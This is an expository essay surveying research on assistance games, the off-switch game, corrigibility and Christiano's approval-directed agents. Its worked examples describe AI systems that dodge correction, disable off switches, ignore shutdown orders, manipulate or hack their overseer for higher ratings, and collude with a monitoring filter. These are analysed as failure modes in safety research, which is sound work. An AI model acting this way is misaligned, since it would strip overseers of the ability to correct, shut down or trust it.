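Fern's user acts only on the goal and the current state of the task. Real people also do things to make themselves understood. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, credit the idea of an assistance game both to Fern's group and to a 2016 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In an assistance game, a human and a machine share one reward function, which depends on parameters $\theta$ that only the human knows at the start. Both try to maximise

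$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t^H,a_t^R;\theta)\right],$$

where $a_t^H$ and $a_t^R$ are the human's and the machine's actions at step $t$. Since the human is also a player, it can be worth their while to take an action that makes less immediate progress but shows the machine what they want. In Hadfield-Menell (2021), *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, this incentive to teach is one of the main differences between assistance games and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which treats behaviour as evidence but doesn't expect anyone to be teaching.

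For example, suppose a person wants to build a pair of blocks, either one red and one green or both red, in any order. The robot initially considers the two goals equally likely. The person starts with a red block. A robot that assumes people pick the order at random concludes that the probability of two reds is two-thirds. But a person who wanted the mixed pair and was trying to teach the robot would have started with green, so a robot that expects teaching can be certain after one block that the person wants two reds.

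Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of assistance games in which this kind of reasoning reveals the goal in a single step, making the rest of the game easy to solve. They also show that standard inference can only perform so well in these games because it ignores the choice among actions that would advance the task equally well.

However, the robot can misunderstand someone who isn't teaching. If the person in the example picks the order at random, the robot will be certain of the wrong goal a quarter of the time. Hadfield-Menell found the same weakness in a setting where the human directs the robot's choices while still learning which of several options is best. The pair could learn as well as possible if the human used their actions purely as a code, but could do arbitrarily badly if the robot decoded those actions differently.

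### Why the best guess is not enough

In an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano shows why a machine that has to learn and act at the same time goes wrong if it simply maximises the reward function that best fits a person's behaviour. In his example, a robot is delivering an item from a shop. It assigns a 60 per cent probability to the user wanting the item at home and 40 per cent to the office. The reward is 1 for the right place and 0 for the wrong one. The robot's route home passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch, so the user could easily correct it.

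A robot that acts on its best guess values a delivery to the user's home at 1 and a delivery to the office at 0. It expects to earn 1 if it avoids the restaurant but only 0.6 if it passes the restaurant, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the user will send it to the office. It would therefore give up as much as 0.4 by taking a detour to avoid being corrected. A robot that took both possible destinations into account would expect 0.6 without feedback and 1 with it, so it would give up as much as 0.4 to meet the user.

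Both robots have the same information and probabilities, but the first treats the correction as a change to its goal, while the second treats it as evidence about a goal it has had all along. Like the first robot, the coffee-serving assistant treated correction as a change to its goal when it had an incentive to disable its learner.

Christiano proposes two solutions. One is to teach the robot what people think of its methods as well as its results, since users would obviously disapprove of a robot that dodged them. This leads to approval-directed agents. The other is to define the robot's utility by what it would infer about the user from all their interactions, including future ones. If the definition included only past interactions, the robot would behave just as badly as before. Christiano finds the second solution more intuitively attractive, but also philosophically subtler and harder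 to apply when a machine can't compute those inferences.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this reasoning to a robot that a person may want to switch off. The robot can take an action immediately, bypassing the person; switch itself off; or propose the action and let the person either allow it or press the off switch. Only the person knows how much the action is worth.

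Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4:

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +1 | If the action is worth −2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Deferring is best because the person allows the action only when it is good. In general, if $U$ is the value of the action, a robot that defers to a rational person expects

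$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0).$$

The right side is the best the robot can do alone. Deferring is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is true even if the robot is quite confident. With a 90 per cent chance of +1, acting is worth 0.7 and deferring is worth 0.9.

The robot has a reason to keep the switch because it can learn from the person's decision, so that decision has to depend on what the action is worth. If a coin toss determined whether the robot went ahead, waiting would be worth −0.1 and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Uncertainty about reward makes no difference to an agent that can't learn more about it, because the agent can replace the possible rewards with their average.

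A software assistant deciding whether to ask a question faces almost the same calculation, except that it must also subtract some amount $c$ for interrupting the user. Asking is then worth $0.6-c$ in the first example and is the best choice if $c$ is below 0.6. In the second, it is best only if $c$ is below 0.2. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that uses this calculation. A language model suggests what an ambiguous request might mean and weighs the possibilities. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions and estimates how much better it could do after hearing them. REVOIR asks only if the expected improvement exceeds $c$.

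This differs from asking questions until little uncertainty remains. In the delivery example, finding out whether the item is a gift would reduce the robot's uncertainty about its user without helping it decide where to go. A system can also learn what the user wants by acting. When the user can easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often answers first and waits to see whether the user objects. The off-switch game doesn't allow this, because the robot would do the damage before the person could object.

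### People who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off, because the toddler is likely to make the wrong decision. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, deferring in the first example is worth $0.6-1.4e$, so the robot should still defer if the person is wrong up to 43 per cent of the time. This limit falls to 18 per cent if the action has a 90 per cent chance of being good, and to about 2 per cent if the chance is 99 per cent. A robot that is more confident it should act will therefore bypass the person at a lower rate of human error.

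In their own version, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person allows an action worth $U$, and let the robot's belief about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the person's decisions respond strongly to what the action is worth. The second is what being overruled would cost on average if the person's decisions had nothing to do with the action's value. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends part of this result to several other models of imperfect rationality. In all of them, the robot has to be uncertain for it to leave the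 switch alone, although uncertainty by itself may not be enough.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that if a human and a machine each see only part of the situation, the machine may have an incentive to disable its off switch, even when the human is perfectly rational. Suppose a maintenance program can tell minor updates from major ones but its user can't. Minor updates are always worth +1. Major ones are worth +1 on a quiet day and −5 on a day with a deadline, and only the user knows which days have deadlines. If half of the updates are major and the program asks about all of them, the user will sensibly refuse every update on deadline days. The program does better by installing minor updates without asking. This program seems harmless, but its user has to trust that it can tell which updates are minor.

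### Shah's use of the result

Shah took up the idea in *Reward uncertainty*, the essay that follows *Human-AI Interaction* in the series. There, Shah proposes that a machine consider all the reward functions the person might have, and uses the assistance game as the formal model. Shah writes that the essay is based especially on ideas heard from Hadfield-Menell, so the influence is unusually well documented.

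Reward uncertainty reverses the incentive to disable the learner. Suppose the coffee-serving assistant scores each day by what the user wants on that day, instead of by its current estimate. If it stops learning, it keeps serving coffee after the user switches to tea and gets only the first ten of the hundred days right, whereas it would get all hundred right if it kept learning and noticed the change at once. Shah uses the off-switch game to make the same point about shutdown. If a person tries to switch the machine off, that is strong evidence that it is doing something they don't want, so it should let them.

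Shah says that the model assumes away two problems from the previous essay, because the human's reward function never changes and the human knows what it is. The change from coffee to tea fits the model only if the fixed function already specifies coffee for the first ten days and tea after that. Finding a function that covered every such change would be the goal of ambitious value learning. The assistance game lets a machine start work before it has learned this function, but still assumes that the function exists. Shah therefore presents the game as a definition of how a human and a machine could be rational together, and warns against treating it as a blueprint for a safe system.

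### A machine with the wrong model

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if they are not. In its example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2-52\theta$. The risky action is worth 2 if $\theta$ is 0 and −50 if $\theta$ is 1. These values of $\theta$ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is correct. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers wrote a plus sign instead of the minus. A robot with this error believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

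The fault coincides with $\theta=1$ in 5 per cent of games, and the loss of 50 lowers the average result by 2.5. Nothing the human does can make up for this, because the best possible result in the other games is 2. Letting the human tell the robot to shut down doesn't help either, because the robot takes the instruction as evidence about $\theta$ and prefers to continue whichever value $\theta$ has.

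If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it does anything else. This gives an average of 0.9, but it works only if the faulty robot has no route that avoids the situation where it would receive the instruction. If it has one, it takes it. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down, but it then shut down even when nothing was wrong. Carey concludes that obedience should depend on a small component that engineers can verify, not on every part of the robot's model being right.

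Smitha Milli and colleagues suggested that a robot should begin by following orders and check whether its model predicts those orders accurately. Carey answers that this check protects only against the errors it can detect. This seems right, and it limits the usefulness of the off-switch theorem, which applies only when the designers have made no mistakes, because people want an off switch mainly to guard against design mistakes.

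### When there is nothing left to learn

A machine that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Once it knows that an action is worth +1, deferring to a human who makes no errors is also worth 1, and any chance of human error makes acting better. This is called the problem of "fully updated deference". A machine might even disable its off switch first, keep learning for as long as that was useful, and then act on what it had learned.

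Shah replies that if the true reward function is among those the machine considers, and the machine reasons well, it will eventually learn what people want. It may then ignore the off switch, but only because its judgment is better than theirs, and people will be better off. On this view the danger comes from a faulty model, as in Carey's example, rather than from the machine having finished learning. But Shah accepts that people want to be able to shut a machine down in case its model is faulty, and concludes that reward uncertainty isn't enough to ensure they can.

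Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* distinguishes two kinds of AI. A "sovereign" AI knows what people want and pursues it without needing their permission, while a corrigible one accepts correction because its designers expect to have made mistakes. Shah's reply shows that a machine with a correct model would be a good sovereign, but the reply doesn't help designers who can't tell whether the model is correct.

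Repeated decisions cause problems even earlier. In an example from *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a robot can propose one of two actions in each of 100 rounds, the first harmful and the second useful. The robot proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the first action is bad, but instead of shutting down, it does nothing for the rest of the round so that it can propose the second action in the next. The problem disappears if the human can also answer "wait", because a shutdown order then means that no other action is worth trying.

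The essay argues that this is a relatively mild failure, since the robot disobeys by pausing and doesn't carry out the action the human rejected. One reader disagreed that such robots were nearly corrigible, because people can correct the robot's beliefs about the reward but not the way it learns from their corrections, so an error in how it learns would remain.

### Knowing how to ask

Shah has also suggested that a well-motivated AI doesn't need a full account of human values if it asks people what they prefer and explains the options and their consequences. If people's answers depended on how it framed a question, it would ask how they wanted such questions framed. Armstrong replied that an AI could do this properly only if it already understood a great deal about human values.

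Even deciding when to ask is difficult. A robot normally doesn't need permission to move six centimetres to the right, but it should ask if there is a cat between it and the wall. The AI also has to work out what people's answers imply about their values, and avoid asking leading questions. In the off-switch example, deferring is worth 0.6 because the person can tell good actions from bad ones. If the robot presented every proposal so persuasively that the person always agreed, deferring would be worth −0.2, the same as acting without permission.

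A reader answered that people do this all the time. Alice can help Bob without knowing what all his values would be after long reflection. She could probably even help an alien, though she would make some mistakes. Armstrong thought that she would first need a theory of how the alien's mind worked, or she would project human assumptions onto it. The reader agreed that she should learn such a theory first, and said that she should be very cautious until she had.

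By this point they disagree mainly about how much an AI has to know before it can ask safely. Armstrong accepts that an AI needn't know all human values in advance if it knows enough to infer the rest, and suggests that other ways of learning values could prepare it to ask good questions. Combining those methods with questions seems more promising than relying on questions alone. Caution gives the AI time to learn, but an AI with a mistaken idea of what matters to people may not notice when it should be cautious.

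### Assistance games on a larger scale

Shah told a reader of *Reward uncertainty* that the main obstacle was practical, because even if researchers knew how a machine should reason about human preferences, they didn't know how to make a neural network reason that way. Until recently, experiments with assistance games had used fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, in which an assistant helps a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game *Minecraft*. Only the person sees a transparent blueprint of the house. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses 1 point.

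They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The assistant learned to build almost nothing, because early in training most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points. Their method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next, and the search uses these predictions to plan.

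Training required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and trained models to imitate them. Pure imitation predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. Adding search produced a simulated person who built at about the same rate as real people. They then compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained more like today's language models:

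| Assistant | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the person's actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Further trained to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were especially impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person removed one or two blocks, it removed others that were wrong for the same reason. Stumpf's email users wanted this kind of help when they complained that the program learned too little from them.

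The experiment shows that a machine can infer a very complicated goal from someone's behaviour while helping with it. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test whether the assistant would let anyone switch it off. The participants knew exactly what they wanted, since the blueprint was in front of them, so the results are weak evidence about people who are still making up their minds. The researchers also didn't compare their assistant with one trained on human preferences, because a single move is hard to judge on its own.

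*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version of the game and gives efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant both learn near-optimal policies. REVOIR applies the approach to language models. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested it on cooking tasks in a simulated household, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied about half of the unstated preferences, roughly as many as an assistant that always asked, with about one-eleventh as many questions. With examples, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent. A model specially trained to ask satisfied 44 per cent and asked five times as many questions.

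Language models also played the users in these tests, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that trials with real people are an important next step. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, they let an ordinary language-model assistant reason longer before it responded. At the higher reasoning settings, it asked very few clarifying questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer and not to check whether it had understood the request.

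## Choosing the action an overseer would approve

In an assistance game, the machine works out what a person values and then decides for itself how best to serve those values. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano had already suggested basing that decision on the person's judgement too. The essay describes an agent, Arthur, and its human overseer, Hugh. For each action it could take, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if he considered that action at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

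### Rating actions instead of outcomes

If $V(a)$ is the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would arrive at for action $a$, Arthur chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[V(a')].$$

A goal-directed agent with utility function $U$ chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[U(\text{outcome}) \mid a'].$$

Consequences matter under both rules, since Hugh should rate an action higher if he expects it to turn out better. The rules differ in whose judgement of the consequences counts. A goal-directed agent takes the action it predicts will have the best outcome, even if nobody would have agreed to it. Arthur takes that action only if it expects Hugh to approve.

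An approval-directed version of the coffee-serving assistant would have no incentive to disable its learner, because its user would obviously rate that action badly. *Abstract approval-direction*, which Christiano wrote about a year after the first essay, applies the same reasoning to shutdown. Suppose an agent has firm instructions to turn itself off but believes it could serve its users better by staying on. It shuts down if the user would approve of that. Even a fully confident agent therefore defers as long as the overseer would want it to, whereas the robot in the off-switch game deferred only while it was uncertain.

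Hugh, the overseer, might decide on reflection that the agent knows best and should carry on. Christiano thinks this is right as long as Hugh has good reason to trust the agent. But he concedes that approval-direction does little to explain how a machine should doubt its own reasoning, and leaves that question to the human.

Judging actions should also be easier than judging outcomes. Hugh would have to become far wiser than anyone now alive to evaluate a whole future, which might last billions of years and be very strange to us, but he needs to know only what Arthur knows to evaluate an action. Christiano's example is an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given Arthur's evidence and the time Arthur has to think.

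The drawback is that Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both him and Hugh, so the weaker of their abilities limits its quality. If Arthur finds a queen sacrifice that wins a chess game in twenty moves, but Hugh would still think after hours of study that it just loses the queen, Arthur plays a different move.

Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh might want such an agent anyway. Hugh takes part only in a hypothetical rating process, so he can oversee many Arthurs while doing something else. The hypothetical Hugh can also think for much longer than is practical in real life, and use powerful computers and many assistants. He can judge very small decisions too, such as how a chess program explores possible moves, instead of the move it finally plays. If he could think carefully about each of the billions of small decisions a program makes every second, the whole system could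 become much smarter than he is.

These advantages depend on Arthur predicting what Hugh would say. The more time and help the imaginary Hugh has, the less he resembles the real one, and the less evidence Arthur has about his answers.

### A bridge that might collapse

Hugh also has to choose how to rate actions. In a simple situation, he can give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0. Christiano shows how this goes wrong when Arthur is uncertain. In his example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It assigns a 1 per cent chance to the bridge collapsing and assumes Hugh knows whether it will. With all-or-nothing ratings, Arthur expects driving to score 0.99 and stopping to score 0.01, so it drives across.

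One remedy is for Hugh to rate what was best given Arthur's knowledge. He would then mark Arthur down for driving over a bridge it did not know to be safe, even if he knew that the bridge was sound. The other is to make the ratings reflect how bad each mistake is. Suppose Hugh rates a fatal crossing 0 and needless caution 0.995. Stopping now has an expected rating of

$$0.99 \times 0.995 + 0.01 \times 1 \approx 0.995,$$

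which beats 0.99, so Arthur stops. A rating of 0.995 implies that a collapse is 200 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Horvitz's threshold gives the same answer. With a harm of 1 and a benefit of 0.005, Arthur should drive only if it is at least 99.5 per cent sure that the bridge will hold.

Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both, and that this is easier if he understands what Arthur is thinking. The second remedy needs precise ratings. If Hugh rated needless caution 0.98 instead of 0.995, stopping would score 0.9802 and Arthur would drive. Few people rating actions one at a time would notice the difference between 0.98 and 0.995. Hugh has avoided writing down a utility function for the whole future, but he still has to judge roughly how bad the immediate mistakes are relative to each other.

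### Three ways to define approval

Christiano did not know what a sophisticated AI would look like, so he imagined a black box that did the hard work and asked how someone could use it to build Arthur.

The most convenient box could assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. Arthur would describe the situation to it, suppose that Hugh had a few hours to rate an action from 0 to 1, and ask what rating he would give. It would repeat this for every available action and take the one with the highest expected rating. A programmer could appoint a wiser overseer just by describing one. No such box existed in 2014. A present-day language model can answer the question, but its answer is a guess about Hugh, so the quality of the agent's choices depends on the accuracy of that guess.

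A much less convenient box could handle only exact statements, such as that a certain algorithm returns a certain output. Hugh's approval would then need a mathematical definition. Christiano had earlier sketched some definitions of approval "upon reflection". He was hesitant about them, but found it promising that any progress was possible in such an extreme case. He expected real systems to fall in between, sharing some but not all human concepts with their designers.

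The third box can only learn from labelled examples, so Hugh has to define approval by giving ratings. At each step $T$, Arthur predicts a value, approval$_T(a)$, for every action $a$, takes the action with the highest prediction, and records what its sensors observe next. Hugh can rate any action at any step, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur updates its predictions from these ratings. Christiano was least comfortable with this version and would not have wanted to use it when much was at stake.

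Learning from examples turned out to be the most relevant of the three. Christiano later added a note to the essay saying that he now thought approval direction could work for systems trained almost entirely by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks. Learning from examples is the closest match to such systems.

The essay also gives a more modest example. Christiano had written a function that chose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, with a crude rule that worked only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" or "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. The program could then follow the model's prediction, or prompt him for more labels when the prediction was uncertain. This is interactive machine learning with an element of active learning, applied to a decision inside a program. Christiano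 used the example to argue that approval-directed components might sometimes be easier to build than goal-directed ones, although he admitted that there is generally far more data about cause and effect than about what a user approves of.

### Avoiding early commitments

An AI with the wrong goal might never correct it. Christiano feared that designers could also lock in subtler mistakes, such as a bad decision theory, bad starting probabilities or a poor way of dealing with infinite quantities. The designers of Arthur, his approval-directed agent, have to decide very little in advance, because in an unforeseen situation Arthur does what its overseer, Hugh, would most approve of. If a decision theory recommended something repugnant, Hugh would rate the action badly and Arthur wouldn't take it. Arthur can also change its own reasoning, and even its overseer, if Hugh approves.

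Oesterheld (2019) tested part of this claim mathematically in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time has prepared two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence of what the predictor did, so taking one box is worth $900,000 on average and taking both is worth $101,000. Causal decision theory counts only the effects of the choice. Because the boxes are already filled, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking one.

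An approval-directed agent involves two decision theories, the one Hugh uses to evaluate actions and the one Arthur uses to maximise its rating. Oesterheld proved that Hugh's theory determines Arthur's action if Hugh bases the rating only on the action. If Hugh follows evidential decision theory, he gives a higher rating to taking one box, and Arthur can get that rating only by taking one box, whichever theory it uses. But if Hugh rates the action after seeing the money, the rating depends on the amount, and Arthur's theory determines its action. If Arthur follows causal decision theory, it will then take both boxes because it expects this to add $1,000 to whatever Hugh sees.

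So the overseer can settle such questions later only if he rates actions before he learns how they turned out. Oesterheld points out that this makes the ratings less accurate and may slow down learning. According to Oesterheld, Christiano considered it crucial that the overseer look only at the action. Yet *Approval directed agents* lists the benefit of hindsight among the resources Hugh might use, and if Hugh rates with hindsight, Arthur's theory again determines the decision. The proof covers single decisions by an agent that has already learned how its world works, so the result may differ for a long series of decisions.

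The freedom to change overseers also creates a risk. One reader pointed out that a manipulator would only need to persuade Hugh to hand over the job once, which is easier than influencing every decision Hugh makes. Arthur would then choose actions the manipulator would approve of. Arthur can correct any mistake its current overseer recognises, but a mistake in choosing the overseer could be permanent because the new overseer might not recognise it.

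### When the ratings or predictions are slightly wrong

Christiano also argued that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. If Hugh feels apathetic and evaluates actions superficially, Arthur behaves half-heartedly rather than aggressively pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values, and somebody soon notices. But an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might fix it. If Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence merely goes to waste.

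In later writing, Christiano compared the possible interpretations of human preferences to a landscape with a huge crater of "good enough" behaviour around the right interpretation. Even a vague understanding of people is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed. An agent that starts anywhere in the crater will ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating the answer, which will eventually lead it to the right behaviour.

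Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to this optimism. As Christiano describes the objection, a system that learns to predict human approval might settle on a general rule, such as that people approve of actions that maximise expected utility. But its idea of utility or probability could differ slightly from theirs. The rule would then work in familiar cases but might favour killing the users in an unfamiliar one, and the system would wrongly predict that they approve.

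Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction. People have already discussed this type of error and say they would not endorse an irreversible and potentially catastrophic action without being consulted. A system can detect that something is wrong just by connecting what people say with what they do. It can also detect that its hypotheses disagree and treat the unfamiliar case as uncertain, so it doesn't have to get the case right at the first attempt. He added that expected-utility maximisation predicts almost no real human decisions, so a good predictor would have no reason to rely on it.

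Carey thought the answer depends on how the agent selects its actions. If it samples from the kinds of things people normally do, an action close to a good one will probably be good too. If it searches for the highest-rated action, it may find one that nobody foresaw. Suppose that a predictor badly overrates one harmful action in every 10,000. A set of 100 randomly chosen options has about a 1 per cent chance of including such an action, but a set of 100,000 almost certainly includes one. Arthur will take it if its mistaken rating is higher than every good action's rating.

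Christiano's reply works for errors in predictions that the predictor can flag as uncertain, but Carey's objection concerns confident errors, for which the argument for graceful failure is much weaker. Limiting the number of options or making the agent prefer ordinary actions would help, but both would also make the agent less useful.

### An overseer who improves

Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for defining what is good by describing how to find out. Christiano regarded approval-direction as a practical form of indirect normativity. An overseer who judged outcomes would have to be extremely intelligent from the start, but one who judges actions can begin with simple agents and become more capable as they do. The agent, Arthur, might advise its overseer, Hugh, while he rates actions, help him design a better overseer, or oversee its own more powerful successor.

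For this to work, each overseer has to approve of moving to a more powerful one and recognise which changes are improvements. Both are hard to guarantee over many steps. If each step has a 99 per cent chance of preserving what matters, the chance of preserving it through 100 steps is only 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance is 90 per cent. Christiano later acknowledged that the probability of error might grow from step to step and that the method might need changes to prevent this.

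He did not think a human overseer had to be quite as smart as the AI. People could take a few days to understand a decision that the AI made in seconds, and they could use other AI systems to help them. But to rate an action properly, Hugh has to learn everything relevant that Arthur knows. In the example of the boxes, Hugh would give the wrong rating if Arthur had seen the diamond and he hadn't. *Abstract approval-direction* leaves open whether AI assistants can keep people that well informed.

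Longer reflection can also change the person reflecting. Someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced they were living in a simulation. Christiano therefore preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. This is safer, but it gives up some of the extra thinking time that was supposed to make up for Hugh's limited ability.

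### Goals inside the agent

To predict how its overseer Hugh would rate an action, the agent Arthur has to decide what to calculate, what to look up and when to stop. If it makes these choices because they lead to accurate predictions, it is pursuing a goal after all. In 2014 Christiano called this problem probably the most important one for further research.

Christiano suggested making the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it. Not every step can be chosen this way, because working out whether Hugh would approve of moving a number from one part of memory to another itself requires moving numbers around. At that level, Arthur follows its program. Christiano pointed out that a goal-directed agent's lowest-level steps also happen because they are in its code.

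*Abstract approval-direction* compares two ways to organise such a system. The agent could choose each internal step to maximise $V(a)$, the rating of the action it finally takes, or each internal decision $i$ could have its own approval function, $V_i$. Suppose one possible step is to search for a software flaw that would let Arthur enter its own ratings. The first method might favour the search, since it could lead to a perfect score. The second would reject it because Hugh would disapprove of the search itself. Christiano preferred the second where feasible. He did not think even the first was very dangerous, because he doubted that an error in reasoning could do irreversible harm within a single action.

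A reader of the 2014 essay replied that supervising the internal steps only moves Hugh's errors one level down. Christiano worried that a system made of approved steps might not behave in an approved way overall. He suspected that the connection between the steps and the overall behaviour might be more fragile than in a goal-directed system, where steps that each serve a goal add up to behaviour that serves it.

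Another researcher doubted whether it was safe to train a system to predict people's plans without understanding how it predicts them. A perfect predictor would be safe, but a system might be excellent at planning towards a goal and only fairly good at working out which goal people have. Its predictions would look right in training, but it might later produce a very effective plan for the wrong goal.

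This concern is more pressing for modern neural networks because their designers choose a training signal but do not write the internal steps. In the original essay, Christiano doubted that this kind of search, which tests possible agents only by their behaviour, could produce an approval-directed agent. Agents that earned approval in tests might care about something else, just as evolution selected people for reproduction without making them reliably maximise it. He later wrote that such a search could probably produce approval-directed agents, though he still wanted either to solve the problem or to understand exactly what stood in the way.

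In *Possibility of act-based agents*, a set of notes on the debate, IssaRice separates two doubts about approval-directed agents. They may turn out to be goal-directed agents that pursue high ratings, or they may start out as intended and develop goal-directed parts that eventually take over. Christiano's proposal to supervise the agent's internal steps addresses both doubts, but it depends on the overseer being able to see and judge those steps.

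### Ratings as a target for manipulation

An agent that optimizes for high ratings might also influence the person who gives them. One reader imagined simulating Hugh, the overseer, showing him a description of every possible action, and letting him turn a dial to show his approval. A search for the highest rating would find a description that brainwashed him into turning the dial all the way up.

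Christiano answered that this was mainly a danger if Arthur searched over long sequences of actions, and that the description would cause harm when Hugh read it, not when Arthur carried out the action. He wanted Hugh to be smarter than the process that proposed the actions, but conceded that a wide enough search would still find actions that Hugh would misjudge.

The version that learns from examples led to a more precise disagreement. Christiano had claimed that Arthur, unlike AIXI, would make no effort to manipulate Hugh's judgements. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations and maximises its future reward. A reader replied that Arthur looked like an AIXI that maximises only its next reward. If some argument could warp Hugh's values and make him give full marks, the reader suggested, Arthur would present it to him.

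Christiano replied that an action has two effects. It determines which of Hugh's ratings Arthur receives, and it may change how Hugh rates everything. Arthur considers only the first effect. Suppose Hugh would normally rate action X 0.5 and action Y 0.6, but taking X would raise all his ratings by 0.2. An agent that maximised the reward it received would take X and get 0.7. Arthur takes Y, because Hugh rates Y 0.1 higher than X whether or not his ratings have gone up.

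The case is harder if manipulation reverses Hugh's preferences. Suppose Arthur can either do nothing or hack Hugh, with these ratings:

| Action | Rating from Hugh as he is | Rating from Hugh after being hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hack Hugh | 0 | 1 |

An agent that maximises its next reward compares 0.9 for doing nothing with 1 for hacking Hugh, and hacks him. Arthur first estimates the probability $q$ that it will hack Hugh. It then expects a rating of $0.9(1-q)$ for doing nothing and $q$ for hacking. Hacking scores higher only if $q$ is above about 0.47, so expecting to hack and expecting not to can both be self-fulfilling. Christiano said it was hard to know which would happen, and that it might depend on the agent's lower-level parts.

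He considered two other protections more important. Each action could be too small to contain a complete plan for seizing control, and approval could be defined as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. In the example, only the first column counts under the second protection, so Arthur does nothing.

All of this requires Hugh to rate actions that Arthur did not take. If he rated only the actions Arthur took, the data would include only the 0.9 and the 1 in the table. Arthur would have no evidence about the other two numbers and might learn that hacking is the better choice.

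Christiano also worried that someone other than Hugh might gain access to the ratings and enter false ones. Because Arthur predicts what the ratings will eventually be, false ratings could influence its behaviour before anyone entered them, and might even lead it to help the intruder gain access.

A later version of the proposal protects the human more directly, because they never evaluate an action that has already affected them. The agent usually takes the action it has selected, but occasionally, at random, it instead sends a description of the action to the person, who scores it between −1 and 1. Training rewards the agent for selecting actions that would score well if reviewed. A second AI system can point out flaws, and the person can consult other AI assistants. However, a description can itself be manipulative, and according to *Abstract approval-direction*, some safety researchers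 consider that reason enough to reject the whole approach.

Christiano had also planned to pass the agents' messages to the person through a slightly less intelligent filter. He dropped the idea when he realised the agents might be able to communicate with the filter, and said this might be a bad omen of surprises to come.

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), Steven Byrnes draws on earlier work by Abram Demski to explain that an agent which tries to win its overseer's future approval has a reason to brainwash them. An approval-directed agent evaluates its plans by the overseer's current standards, and the overseer would not currently want to be brainwashed. Byrnes compares this with pride. If Alex is proud of being honest and admires Hugh for valuing honesty, Alex won't want to win Hugh's respect by deceiving him, even if the deception would certainly succeed,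 because the plan already seems shameful when Alex imagines what Hugh would think of it.

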